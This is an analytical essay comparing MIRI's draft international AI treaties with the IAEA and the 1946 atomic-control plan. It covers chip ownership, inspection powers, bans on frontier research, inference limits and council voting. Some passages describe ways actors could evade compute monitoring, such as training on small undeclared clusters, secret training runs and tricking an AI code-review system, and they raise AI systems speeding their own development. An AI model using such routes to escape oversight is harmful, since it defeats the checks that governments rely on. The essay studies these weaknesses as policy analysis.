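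| Inspection | The Authority's staff | IAEA staff | ISIA staff | Inspectors from member states, whom the CTB coordinates |
| Destruction | The Authority, as owner | The owner; the IAEA decides when safeguards end | The owner, under ISIA's supervision | The owner, under supervision that the CTB arranges |

### Title stays with the present owners

Neither of MIRI's drafts would give the chips to an international body. According to the notes to the September draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, governments would not have to take ownership either, and Scher and colleagues kept this explanation in November. Even someone who had to move a small cluster into another person's building would still own the chips.

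Some chips could still change owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might buy chips from willing sellers and place them in monitored facilities. A government could also force a sale through eminent domain. In both cases the new owner would be a national government. If the treaty's Executive Council found a violation, it could require the offender to give up AI hardware, but neither draft specifies who would receive it.

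Ownership would also depend on membership. Under both drafts, only parties to the treaty may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

The drafts therefore follow the safeguards model on ownership and daily operation. Scher and colleagues compare their monitoring to the IAEA's, under which a state without nuclear weapons may have nuclear materials if inspectors can check that it uses them peacefully.

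The two drafts differ over who would carry out inspections. The September draft gives the job to ISIA's own staff, much as the IAEA uses its own. The November draft gives it to inspectors from the member states, coordinated by the CTB, and adds separate American and Chinese verification programmes. The CTB would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, because the drafters expect each to trust only its own analysis. Inspection in the November draft is therefore closer to that of the Cold War arms treaties, in which rivals checked each other, than to that of the IAEA.

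### Powers that go beyond inspection

Suppose a Brazilian hospital group owns 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices, and Brazil has joined the November agreement. The hospital group would have to move its chips into a monitored building. It could still run existing models on them and train small models of up to 10²² FLOP, a limit its chips would reach in about two days, but it would need permission for almost anything else.

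If the hospital wanted to sell ten chips or move them to another city, the CTB would have to approve first. The September draft also required ISIA to authorise every sale or transfer, although its separate rule on moving chips only required that ISIA have a chance to watch. Both drafts contain a presumption that the agency will approve transfers of chips among members, so the practical difference may be small.

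The hospital might also have to move its chips a second time. If Brazil's chips were in 300 buildings and inspectors could watch only 100, the government would have to comply if the CTB asked it to use fewer sites. Neither draft sets a number of sites, and the only standard in both is what inspectors can feasibly monitor.

The rule that owners must switch off any chips the CTB cannot check is more drastic, because it would apply even if the hospital had done nothing wrong. The CTB could also limit the chips' speed or the length of the numbers they used.

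The IAEA has no comparable power over a national reactor. If its Board finds that a state has broken its commitments, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It may also suspend its assistance and ask for the return of materials it has supplied. Meanwhile, the state can keep running a reactor that it built and fuelled itself.

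The strictest requirement applies to medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the hospital wants to train a model to read scans using 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take its chips about nine days. Unless the CTB made an exception for medical software, the hospital would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors. Either could refuse or ask for changes, and the text doesn't limit refusals to code that uses unapproved techniques.

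Under the September draft, one international agency would have made this decision, and the hospital could have started if the agency had not replied within 30 days. The agency could have extended its deadline without limit, but only by giving notice each time, and Brazil could have appealed against excessive delay. The November draft reversed the default, so an official could block the run by not replying. Washington and Beijing could each veto medium-sized training in any country, including each other's, but Brazil could not veto theirs.

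### Do these powers amount to custody?

Under the November draft, owners would need an outsider's consent for medium-sized training runs and transfers of chips, which is a form of custody. An owner who only wanted to run an old chatbot would not need consent each time, which is closer to safeguards, though he could lose the use of his chips if inspectors could not check them.

Who would physically hold the chips is less clear. The hospital's chips would be in someone else's building, which could be a commercial data center in São Paulo. Neither draft requires an international body to run the building or keep a key. Foreign inspectors would use cameras and seals there to detect whether someone had moved a chip, but this equipment would not prevent anyone from moving one.

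The requirement for consent is also only a legal rule. If Brazil's government told the data center to start a run that the Chinese inspector had refused to approve, the chips would still work. The inspectors would see the run and report it, as they would under safeguards. In true custody, a cheat would have to get past a physical barrier, such as a lock. The CTB could come closer to this by requiring slow cables between chips, and the November draft also mentions remote shutdown switches. Until inspectors had installed such barriers, the November draft would create legal custody but give inspectors little more physical control than safeguards do.

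This matters most when a government is determined to break the treaty. A company that needs two signatures will usually wait for them because its own government can punish it for going ahead without them, but a government that has decided to cheat doesn't face that threat.

### The IAEA's middle ground

The IAEA's founders also wanted it to do more than inspect. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, he hoped it would help shrink military stockpiles by drawing fissile material into peaceful use. The Statute, published on the IAEA's website, has three articles on supplying materials, services and projects before those on safeguards. A member that gave the agency uranium would lose control over it. Under the English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), no member may insist that its contribution be kept separately or choose the project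 that uses it.

The article on safeguards lets the agency take custody of some of the plutonium that a chemical plant separates from a reactor's used fuel. The Gesetzblatt der DDR reproduces the agency's right to approve the method of separation and to require the owner to deposit any plutonium it does not need for research or for reactors that exist or are under construction. If a country recovered 500 kilograms of plutonium and its reactors needed 300, for example, the agency could require it to deposit the other 200. The country would keep its claim to the deposited plutonium and could have it back promptly when it needed it for the same peaceful purposes.

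The agency has hardly used this power. Between 1978 and 1982, government experts discussed an international plutonium store based on it, but they could not agree on the rules, including the conditions for withdrawing plutonium. The power applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties ask for safeguards, and only as far as it is relevant to them. The standard safeguards agreements under the NPT do not contain it. The Statute also requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States" (British treaty print, FCDO 1958). That clause does not cancel the deposit power, but it is consistent with the agency's powers coming largely from agreements that states choose to sign.

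MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this weakness. It includes the consent rules in its own text and applies them to every large cluster, so a country could not join without accepting them. But the history of the deposit clause shows that governments may accept a power in a founding text and then never agree on how to use it.

In 2005 an expert group under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, reported on ways to put enrichment and the separation of plutonium under multilateral control. Its suggestions ranged from guarantees of fuel supply to new plants that several countries would jointly own, and included making existing national plants multinational if their owners agreed. The group thought that partners with staff in the same plant could watch each other closely, but recognised that such plants might spread sensitive knowledge.

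One result of this thinking is a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The IAEA's Board approved it in 2010, and the last of its planned stock arrived in 2019. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which a Kazakh plant stores for it. If politics or another exceptional event cuts off a country's supply of reactor fuel, the country can apply to buy from the bank, provided it meets conditions that include a good record under safeguards.

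The agency owns the bank's uranium and a national plant holds it, which is the reverse of the arrangement under the deposit power. But low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and states and companies still own the plants that carry out this dangerous stage. A similar institution for AI might own a data center that ran existing models for countries with few chips. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining their coalition, but they do not propose that an international agency own the infrastructure.

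### Would an owner know more than an inspector?

Barnard and colleagues preferred an owner to an inspector partly because they expected an owner to learn more and attract better people. They wrote that inspectors would have a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

Later events lend some support to their point about knowledge. The enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The board thought this would probably continue, but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Engineers later built gas centrifuges, which need much less space and power and are easier to hide. The IAEA ran no enrichment plants of its own and depended partly on others to find hidden ones. Scher and colleagues note that member states gave the agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence from states led it to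 demand a special inspection in North Korea.

These cases do not show that an owner would have done better. By the time Iran built its centrifuges, the IAEA already knew how such machines worked, but it needed to know where they were. An agency that ran enrichment plants in other countries would have known more about centrifuges, but would not necessarily have found a hidden hall in Iran. It might have had an advantage if its engineers had already been working in the country, as the 1946 plan intended.

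The argument that ownership would give an agency the knowledge to catch cheats is weaker still for an AI treaty that bans large training runs. The Atomic Development Authority would have stayed ahead of cheats by continuing to develop atomic energy. An agency that owned every large AI cluster would learn how to run old models and maintain the equipment, which would help it spot a false power reading or a doctored log. But a cheat would gain most from new methods, such as a way to train a large model over slow connections, and the agency could discover these only by doing research that the treaty restricts. The single laboratory that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 could do that research, but it would also do the work that MIRI's drafters consider too dangerous for anyone to do.

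The drafters instead give inspectors other ways to learn. The CTB would review the code of medium-sized runs, test the finished models and lead research into better monitoring. It would also help place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research. It could run its tests at its own facilities, so it would probably own some computers. Scher and colleagues expect the reviews to keep the CTB "(somewhat) up to date" with progress in training methods. The qualification is fair because declared runs may use only approved techniques, and someone with a forbidden technique would not submit it for review.

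Finding inspectors may be easier than it was in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They acknowledge that a halt would put some of these people out of work. An able physicist in 1946 could build reactors instead of inspecting them, but under a halt an AI researcher could not lawfully build frontier models anywhere. Verifying what a chip has computed is also difficult enough to interest good engineers. Some might still prefer to work on robots or medical software, which would remain legal.

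The IAEA has recruited inspectors for more than six decades, so the board was probably too pessimistic about whether anyone competent would want the job. Nobody has created an agency that also builds and runs plants, so it is unknown whether one would have attracted better people.

### What ownership would cost

Buying all of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, would have cost an international agency around $470 billion. By Epoch AI's figures on ownership, about $330 billion of this would have gone to five American companies. The real price could be quite different, because newer chips cost less for the same computing capacity and the agency might also have to buy the buildings and their power supply. A ban on large training runs would reduce the value of the chips, so governments could save money by announcing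 the ban before buying, though the owners would probably sue.

MIRI's drafts leave ownership of the chips unchanged, which avoids most of this cost, but owners might still claim compensation. An owner whose chips had to stay switched off for years would still own them but could do almost nothing with them, and the drafts' articles do not promise any payment. An American company might argue in court that the government had effectively taken its property and owed compensation, even without a transfer of ownership.

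Commercial secrets would be hard to protect whether an agency owned the chips or only inspected them. An agency that operated the chips would handle its customers' data every day, though encryption could hide some of it. It would, however, have fewer private firms to inspect, which was one attraction of ownership in 1946. A multinational staff can also take knowledge back to their own countries. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs that Pakistan used in its weapons programme.

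The November draft does not protect secrets especially well either. A Chinese official could read the code and data for an American company's medium-sized training run before deciding whether to approve it, but could not take any data or storage devices out of the building. The CTB would also have to guard the data against copying and disclosure, and no country would get access to another's finished model without the owner's permission. But the company's report to the CTB must include all its training code, and another article requires the CTB to give both governments all the information it receives. The drafters would need to say which rule prevails. Under their September text, ISIA would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation.

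The most serious objection to an owning agency is that it would concentrate power. If it could make 15 million H100-equivalents work together at half speed, it would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two minutes. The chips are too scattered to all work together, but a tenth of them would need only about 22 minutes. An agency with that much hardware could break the ban more easily than anyone it was supposed to police, and other countries would have few chips of their own to respond with.

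Scher and colleagues accept some risk of abuse because they think the present course, which could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, is more dangerous. They also recommend multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and openness. Their argument for a treaty would apply whether the agency owned the chips or inspected them.

The better argument against an agency that owns the chips is that it could carry out a secret training run with only its own staff. MIRI's drafts divide the rights over the chips among several parties, so a conspirator at a declared site would need the operator's help and would have to deceive or win over both the American and the Chinese inspectors. The host government might notice too. But this division gives little protection against the United States and China acting together, because they could approve a project of their own without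 any other member's signature.

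## Does AI have a dangerous stage that can be isolated?

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could propose an international monopoly in 1946 because engineers could tell dangerous atomic activities from safe ones, and the dangerous ones all depended on uranium, which was scarce enough for a single body to control. A treaty on AI chips needs similar conditions, even if it relies only on bans and inspections rather than a monopoly. Inspectors must be able to recognise the dangerous activity, and that activity must require something few people have.

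### Scarce chips and an artificial limit

AI chips have the kind of scarcity that control requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them. Peter Barnett, one of the drafters, expects this to last for some time because new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). He is less confident about chips already sold. Unless governments intervene, the number of chips spread among many owners will grow, and he thinks this may be impossible to reverse.

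Outsiders can also see the largest data centers, and the 16-chip rule gives inspectors a danger signal for smaller sites.

Dangerous uses of chips are harder to separate from safe ones. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy emphasise this difference. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and software is difficult to detect. Barnett's own definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model is broad enough to include one that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. No test can yet establish whether a model fits this definition, whereas chemists can identify uranium.

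The drafters therefore use the number of operations as a proxy for danger. The physical properties of uranium do not change, but the 16-chip limit reflects what developers knew about training models in mid-2025, and they learn more every year.

### How better methods shrink the limit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress in AI: computing power, algorithms and data. If a treaty limits only computing power, developers can still improve the other two and get a more capable model from the same chips.

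Suppose a certain ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 2025, and the requirement falls threefold each year. Three years later, the same ability takes 10²⁴ divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years for the first run but only 27 days for the second. To keep the time at two years, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about 0.6, so anyone with a single H100 would be over it.

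The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models built between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the computation needed to match a given score fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. That estimate could be too high if developers had tuned their newer models to the tests. The paper forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds a fall of several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing the statistical assumptions can alter some estimates almost tenfold.

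*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the study by Ho and colleagues. Spread evenly, the lower estimate is a factor of about 2.25 a year.

The table shows how far governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to keep the protection it gave at the start.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
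|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 7.1 chips | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold (the rate Scher and colleagues use) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's forecast) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest estimate) | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.00007 |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that small training runs benefit much less from new methods than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years might be only 20-fold. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about ten seconds, so this is weak evidence that gains would also be small for 16 chips running for weeks. Small gains on clusters of that size would be good for the treaty.

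Progress can also come in jumps. Most of the gain in the same study came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. They worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement, because the agency might have no time to lower the limit. They also fear that someone will find a different approach to AI that needs few chips or none.

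These calculations keep protection at its 2025 level, which may be stricter than necessary. The drafters did not consider models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous in 2025, so the limit leaves some margin. After three years of threefold annual gains, however, someone running 16 chips for two years could match a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2025. Only about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Nobody knows how large the margin is, because nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

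### What research the treaty would forbid

If the limit kept falling, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. They want to slow the improvement in methods instead, and Article VIII of their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
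- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the limits on training;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

More efficient chips are on the list partly because they use less electricity, which would make a secret data center harder to find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a memory limit to the 16-chip rule, after research suggested that the original wording left a loophole for training outside monitored facilities.

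Researchers could keep working on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, as long as their work did not advance general abilities. A division of the CTB would sort restricted research into controlled work, which it would monitor, and banned work. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned work.

Suppose a hospital's engineers are training a model to read X-rays and discover a trick that halves the cost of training any model. Under Article IX, their government would provide a secure channel for reporting the discovery and then try to contain it. It would also have to set penalties severe enough to deter anyone from pursuing such work deliberately.

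The ban would have to cover data as well. Epoch AI suggests that better data, rather than cleverer algorithms, may account for most of the recent gains. The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, so the agency could restrict both. The restrictions would then apply to many people who collect and clean data and may not think of themselves as AI researchers.

### Could anyone enforce a research ban?

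Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might do banned work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes 28 measures that could help, though he does not count all of them as verification in the usual sense. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for declared organisations, and five for declared chips. The other three would limit the spread of algorithms, data and models that can do AI research.

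Some of the measures need little new technology. Scher suggests modelling a whistleblower programme on an American one for financial fraud, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures are less mature. An AI system might read all the code at a high-risk company and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system into approving it. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability.

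The main difficulty is that researchers can test many ideas on very little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The treaty's limit for unmonitored chips is twice that, so a researcher could do banned work on equipment that was legal to own. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

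Several things make the problem smaller than this suggests. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a researcher who wanted to be sure an idea worked would need more chips, which would make the research easier to detect. There are probably tens of thousands of relevant researchers at most. Most people also obey the law, and companies do not usually invest in work that could send their staff to prison. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

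If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the yearly gain would drop from threefold to about 12 percent. The 16-chip limit would need to fall only to about 11.5 after three years, and would take thirty years to reach 0.6. Progress might not slow that much, since the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas. A general fall in effort would do little to stop a government that ordered its best scientists to continue in secret, which is the first threat Scher considers.

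### The objection from free inquiry

The American board of 1946 thought that attempts to suppress scientific inquiry always fail. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

American precedents for restricting technical information leave the law unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act are compatible with freedom of speech. The United States also used its arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996.

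A ban on AI research would affect far more people than either of these restrictions. A lecturer who explained a forbidden training method would break the law, even if the students wanted to use it for weather forecasts. Scher's list also includes employee-monitoring software, which would show outside inspectors what researchers did on their work computers. The draft tries to limit the harm by protecting applied research, but people often cannot tell in advance which research will have general uses. Google researchers, for example, introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which an official could reasonably have classed as applied research at the time.

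Scher and colleagues hope to confine the damage to the field of AI, and suggest that governments begin by restricting funding and publication. These restrictions would probably discourage most researchers without the need to search laboratories. They would also end the open criticism by which scientists find each other's mistakes, including those in AI safety work that depends on the same methods.

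### Running a model instead of training one

Inference is harder to isolate than training. Developers may use between 10,000 and 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett points out that a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. People could therefore run such a model on a cluster small enough that they would not have to declare it.

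The drafters could accept this in August 2025 because they judged that running then-current models would not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. This judgement is worth checking because a model may become more capable when it computes for longer, and it may help people do AI research.

GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that a shift from training to inference could undermine rules based on the size of training runs. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow at MIRI, tested this concern against published test results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text) to match the score that models with ten times the training reached with about 111,000. He describes this as roughly a 25-fold increase in inference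 for a tenfold reduction in training, although the two token counts give only a 14-fold increase. More importantly, the gains from longer computation levelled off in every period he examined, so someone with a small model could not keep improving its results simply by letting it run longer.

This is fairly reassuring about the training limits. Ruiloba Portilla is less sure about another route, in which developers pay for long computations to produce good examples and then train the next model on them. Such examples were becoming much cheaper, since the cost of running one standard set of tests had been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. He could not see whether companies were already improving their models this way.

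The evidence on AI research has changed more since August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to show differences between them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

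Anthropic also cites METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the Claude Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. But public tests cannot measure how much AI systems speed up AI development, which Anthropic argues requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions in a survey of how people used the model. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. More broadly, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the public depends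 almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Even a model that could do all the thinking would need chips for its experiments, and inspectors could watch the larger clusters. Scher says nobody has publicly established how much a chip shortage slows frontier research. If the effect is small, the treaty has a serious problem. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems could keep speeding up their own progress through better software alone, limits on hardware would not stop them from becoming very powerful very quickly. A ban on human researchers would not help much either, because a program is easier to copy and hide than a scientist.

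The drafters' judgement of August 2025 may still be right about the models available then, but it is a poor guide to those of late 2026. In August 2026 Barnett still wrote that governments could let people run existing models because these were not catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of danger includes models that substantially help to develop dangerous ones. The public evidence is too weak to establish whether the best current models speed up research enough to meet that definition.

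If governments decided that some models were too dangerous to run, inspectors could search users' requests for forbidden work, or check that chips ran only approved models. The first method would expose private conversations unless a machine read them. Both would require governments to find and monitor much smaller clusters. Barnett sees no practical way to prove that a company has deleted every copy of its model, so governments could not rely on a promise to do so.

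### Denatured fuel

The 1946 board also had to decide what it could safely leave in national hands. It wanted nations to run some power reactors themselves, so it proposed that the Authority supply them with "denatured" fuel. This was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element, which would make it unsuitable for bombs but still useful in a reactor. The board believed a country would need a large and complicated plant to reverse the process. It warned that new discoveries might change this, and that the line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant review.

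Newspapers paid more attention to the promise of denaturing than to the warning about its limits. In April 1946, scientists from the bomb project cautioned in a public statement that denaturing alone could not remove the danger of atomic war. In June, Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

Denaturing worked least well for plutonium. In 1962 the United States detonated a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of the unwanted form than weapons designers prefer. It disclosed the test in 1977. Uranium with only a few percent uranium-235, such as ordinary reactor fuel, is still unsuitable for a bomb. But making that fuel takes more than half the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, and modern centrifuges can do the rest in much smaller plants than the board had seen.

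MIRI's draft also treats existing models as safe in private hands, though it would let the CTB lower the limits as methods improved. If that judgment proved wrong, the CTB would have less time to correct it than the Authority would have had, and fewer ways to do so. Sixteen years passed between the board's report and the plutonium test, while AI models took only about fifteen months to master a test of reproducing published research that they had mostly failed in 2024. The Authority would also have owned the fuel it leased out and could have demanded it back, whereas nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it.

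## Who would run the regime, and how would they vote?

As training methods improve, somebody will have to keep lowering the treaty's limits, sometimes within days of a discovery. Somebody must also approve inspections, choose the agency's head and set its budget. MIRI's September 2025 draft gave most of these decisions to a 15-member council, while its November draft gave most of them to just two governments.

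### A council of fifteen

The September draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would give its agency, ISIA, the same three organs as the organisation that runs the CWC: a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The governments that wrote the NPT could leave inspections to the IAEA, which already existed. No such body exists for AI, as the website's *Article III* points out, so the treaty has to create one.

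Each member would have one vote in the conference. The conference would meet at least once a year to set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the council's 15 members for two-year terms. The other five seats would always belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Security Council has the same mix of seats, but the five would not have the veto on ISIA's council that they have there.

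Most decisions would need a simple majority, or eight votes if all 15 members took part, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. A few decisions would need two thirds, or ten of 15 votes, including the choice of a Director-General and any exemption from the training limits for activities such as medical software. The elected members could pass these without the permanent members only if all ten agreed. If only the United States and China voted no, they would lose 13 to 2.

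The five could block decisions more easily by staying away than by voting no. The council needs ten of its 15 members present to decide anything, so if the five and one ally boycotted a meeting, it couldn't even approve an inspection. Any six members could do this, whereas seven who attended and voted no would lose by 8 to 7. The drafters could fix this by letting the council meet again a day later without a quorum.

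The permanent seats also have little to do with AI. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, and the outgoing Board chooses some of them because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for chips would favour the Netherlands, where ASML builds its lithography machines, and South Korea, which makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Under the September draft, those two countries would have to win elections to get seats, while France and Russia would have permanent ones.

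### The change to two governments

In November the drafters dropped the conference and reduced the council to the United States and China. The council would act only when both countries agreed, and either could veto the CTB's decisions.

Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who has power over AI, since no agreement could work without both countries and both would have a large say whatever its terms. They also argue that the agreement will be more responsive and flexible if fewer governments have to approve changes to it.

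The argument about speed depends on the veto. Suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a change and decides independently. Two governments would both agree 81 percent of the time, but fifteen would all agree only 21 percent of the time. A council whose members all have vetoes therefore has to be small to act quickly. The September council did not have this problem, because eight of its fifteen votes were enough. The stronger reason for the change is that neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other states decide what it may do with its chips. The Soviet Union had the same worry in 1946, when most of the UN Atomic Energy Commission tended to side with the United States.

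Great powers accept majority votes in some international bodies. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found, by 19 votes to 3, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, although Russia and China voted against. But the Board cannot impose sanctions, so great powers lose little when they are outvoted there. They would risk more on the AI council, which could order a member to give up hardware.

Unanimity is the oldest voting rule for international bodies. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the practice spread after the First World War. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank later gave some members more votes than others. Neither MIRI draft uses weighted votes. If votes followed ownership of AI computing capacity,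 71 percent of which belongs to five American companies, the United States would have a permanent majority and China would have no reason to join.

The council would have only two members, so its decisions would often depend on what happens when they disagree. In that case, no new inspection would go ahead and the existing limits would stay in place. A long disagreement would therefore leave the ban in force while the limits became outdated and suspicious sites went uninspected.

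Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join the council later, and leave this to negotiation. MIRI's summary is less definite, describing a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two founders. The founders would have a reason to keep others out, because each new member would also have a veto. They could invite selected countries to join debates and see sensitive information, but those countries would have no vote.

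### Thirty days of emergency power

Both drafts let the Director-General act alone if waiting would create a security risk. The Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research, and the change lasts thirty days. Under the September draft, the council would then have had 24 hours to seek consensus before deciding by a majority of those present and voting. Under the November draft, the change lapses unless both governments approve it.

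If somebody published a method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold, the Director-General could lower the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day, and inspectors would refuse any larger run. Cutting the limit on undeclared chips from 16 to 1.6 H100-equivalents would achieve much less. Owners have 120 days to move their clusters when the treaty begins, but the drafts set no separate period for clusters that a lower limit brings in later. A laboratory with eight H100s might not find space in a monitored building before the old limit returned.

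The drafts don't specify whether the Director-General could reissue an emergency order after its 30 days are up. The November text gives each government a veto over the CTB's decisions and makes no exception for emergency orders, so Washington or Beijing could probably cancel one within hours. The power would be most useful when both governments were willing to act but slow to do so.

The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Under the November rules, a recall requires both governments to agree, so neither could on its own dismiss a Director-General for siding with the other. But they would also have to agree on a successor, and the draft has no rule for who would run the CTB if they couldn't.

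### Who pays and who can change the treaty

The table compares the two drafts with the IAEA and the CWC.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft | IAEA | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, 5 of them permanent | United States and China at first | 35 members, some chosen for their nuclear technology | 41 members, elected by region |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus | Majority of those voting | Two thirds of all members on matters of substance |
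| Amending the treaty | No member may object | Consensus of the council | Two thirds of the conference, then acceptance by two thirds of members | Majority of members, with no vote against |
| Who pays | All members | Council members | All members | All members |

Under the September draft, any member could propose an amendment. A third of the members would have to support discussing it, and a single vote against would defeat it, so in a treaty with 190 members, San Marino could block a change that the other 189 wanted. An amendment recommended by the council would pass unless a member rejected it within 90 days. The veto would matter less for the numerical limits, which the council could change by majority without amending the treaty. But the voting rules and the purposes of each article would probably never change. Even a two-thirds rule can be slow. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved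 an enlargement of the Board to 43 seats, and about 25 years later too few governments had accepted it for it to take effect.

Under the November draft, the two governments could amend any part of the treaty, including the governance structure, if both agreed. They would have to send the text of the amendment to the other members and explain it, but those members would have no vote. The other members could suggest amendments, which the council "is not obligated to adopt". The council would also invite them to a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no stated power to decide anything.

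A treaty amendment does not normally bind a state that has rejected it, unless the treaty says otherwise. By joining the November agreement, however, a state would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed. If it disliked the result, it could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues write that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. That is true if only one of the two governments wants larger models, but if both do, nobody else can stop them. According to a note to the same article, revisions need substantial support from the parties, which describes the September text better than the November one.

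Each draft ties funding to voting. All ISIA members would contribute on a scale based on the United Nations' scale, with minimum and maximum shares. On the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 percent and China about 20 percent. Under the November draft, only council members would pay, so the United States and China would at first cover the whole budget, in shares they agreed between themselves. This is cheaper for poor countries but makes the CTB fragile. If the two split the cost equally and one stopped paying, the CTB would lose half its income. Neither draft gives a figure for the cost.

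### Plans that leave the question open

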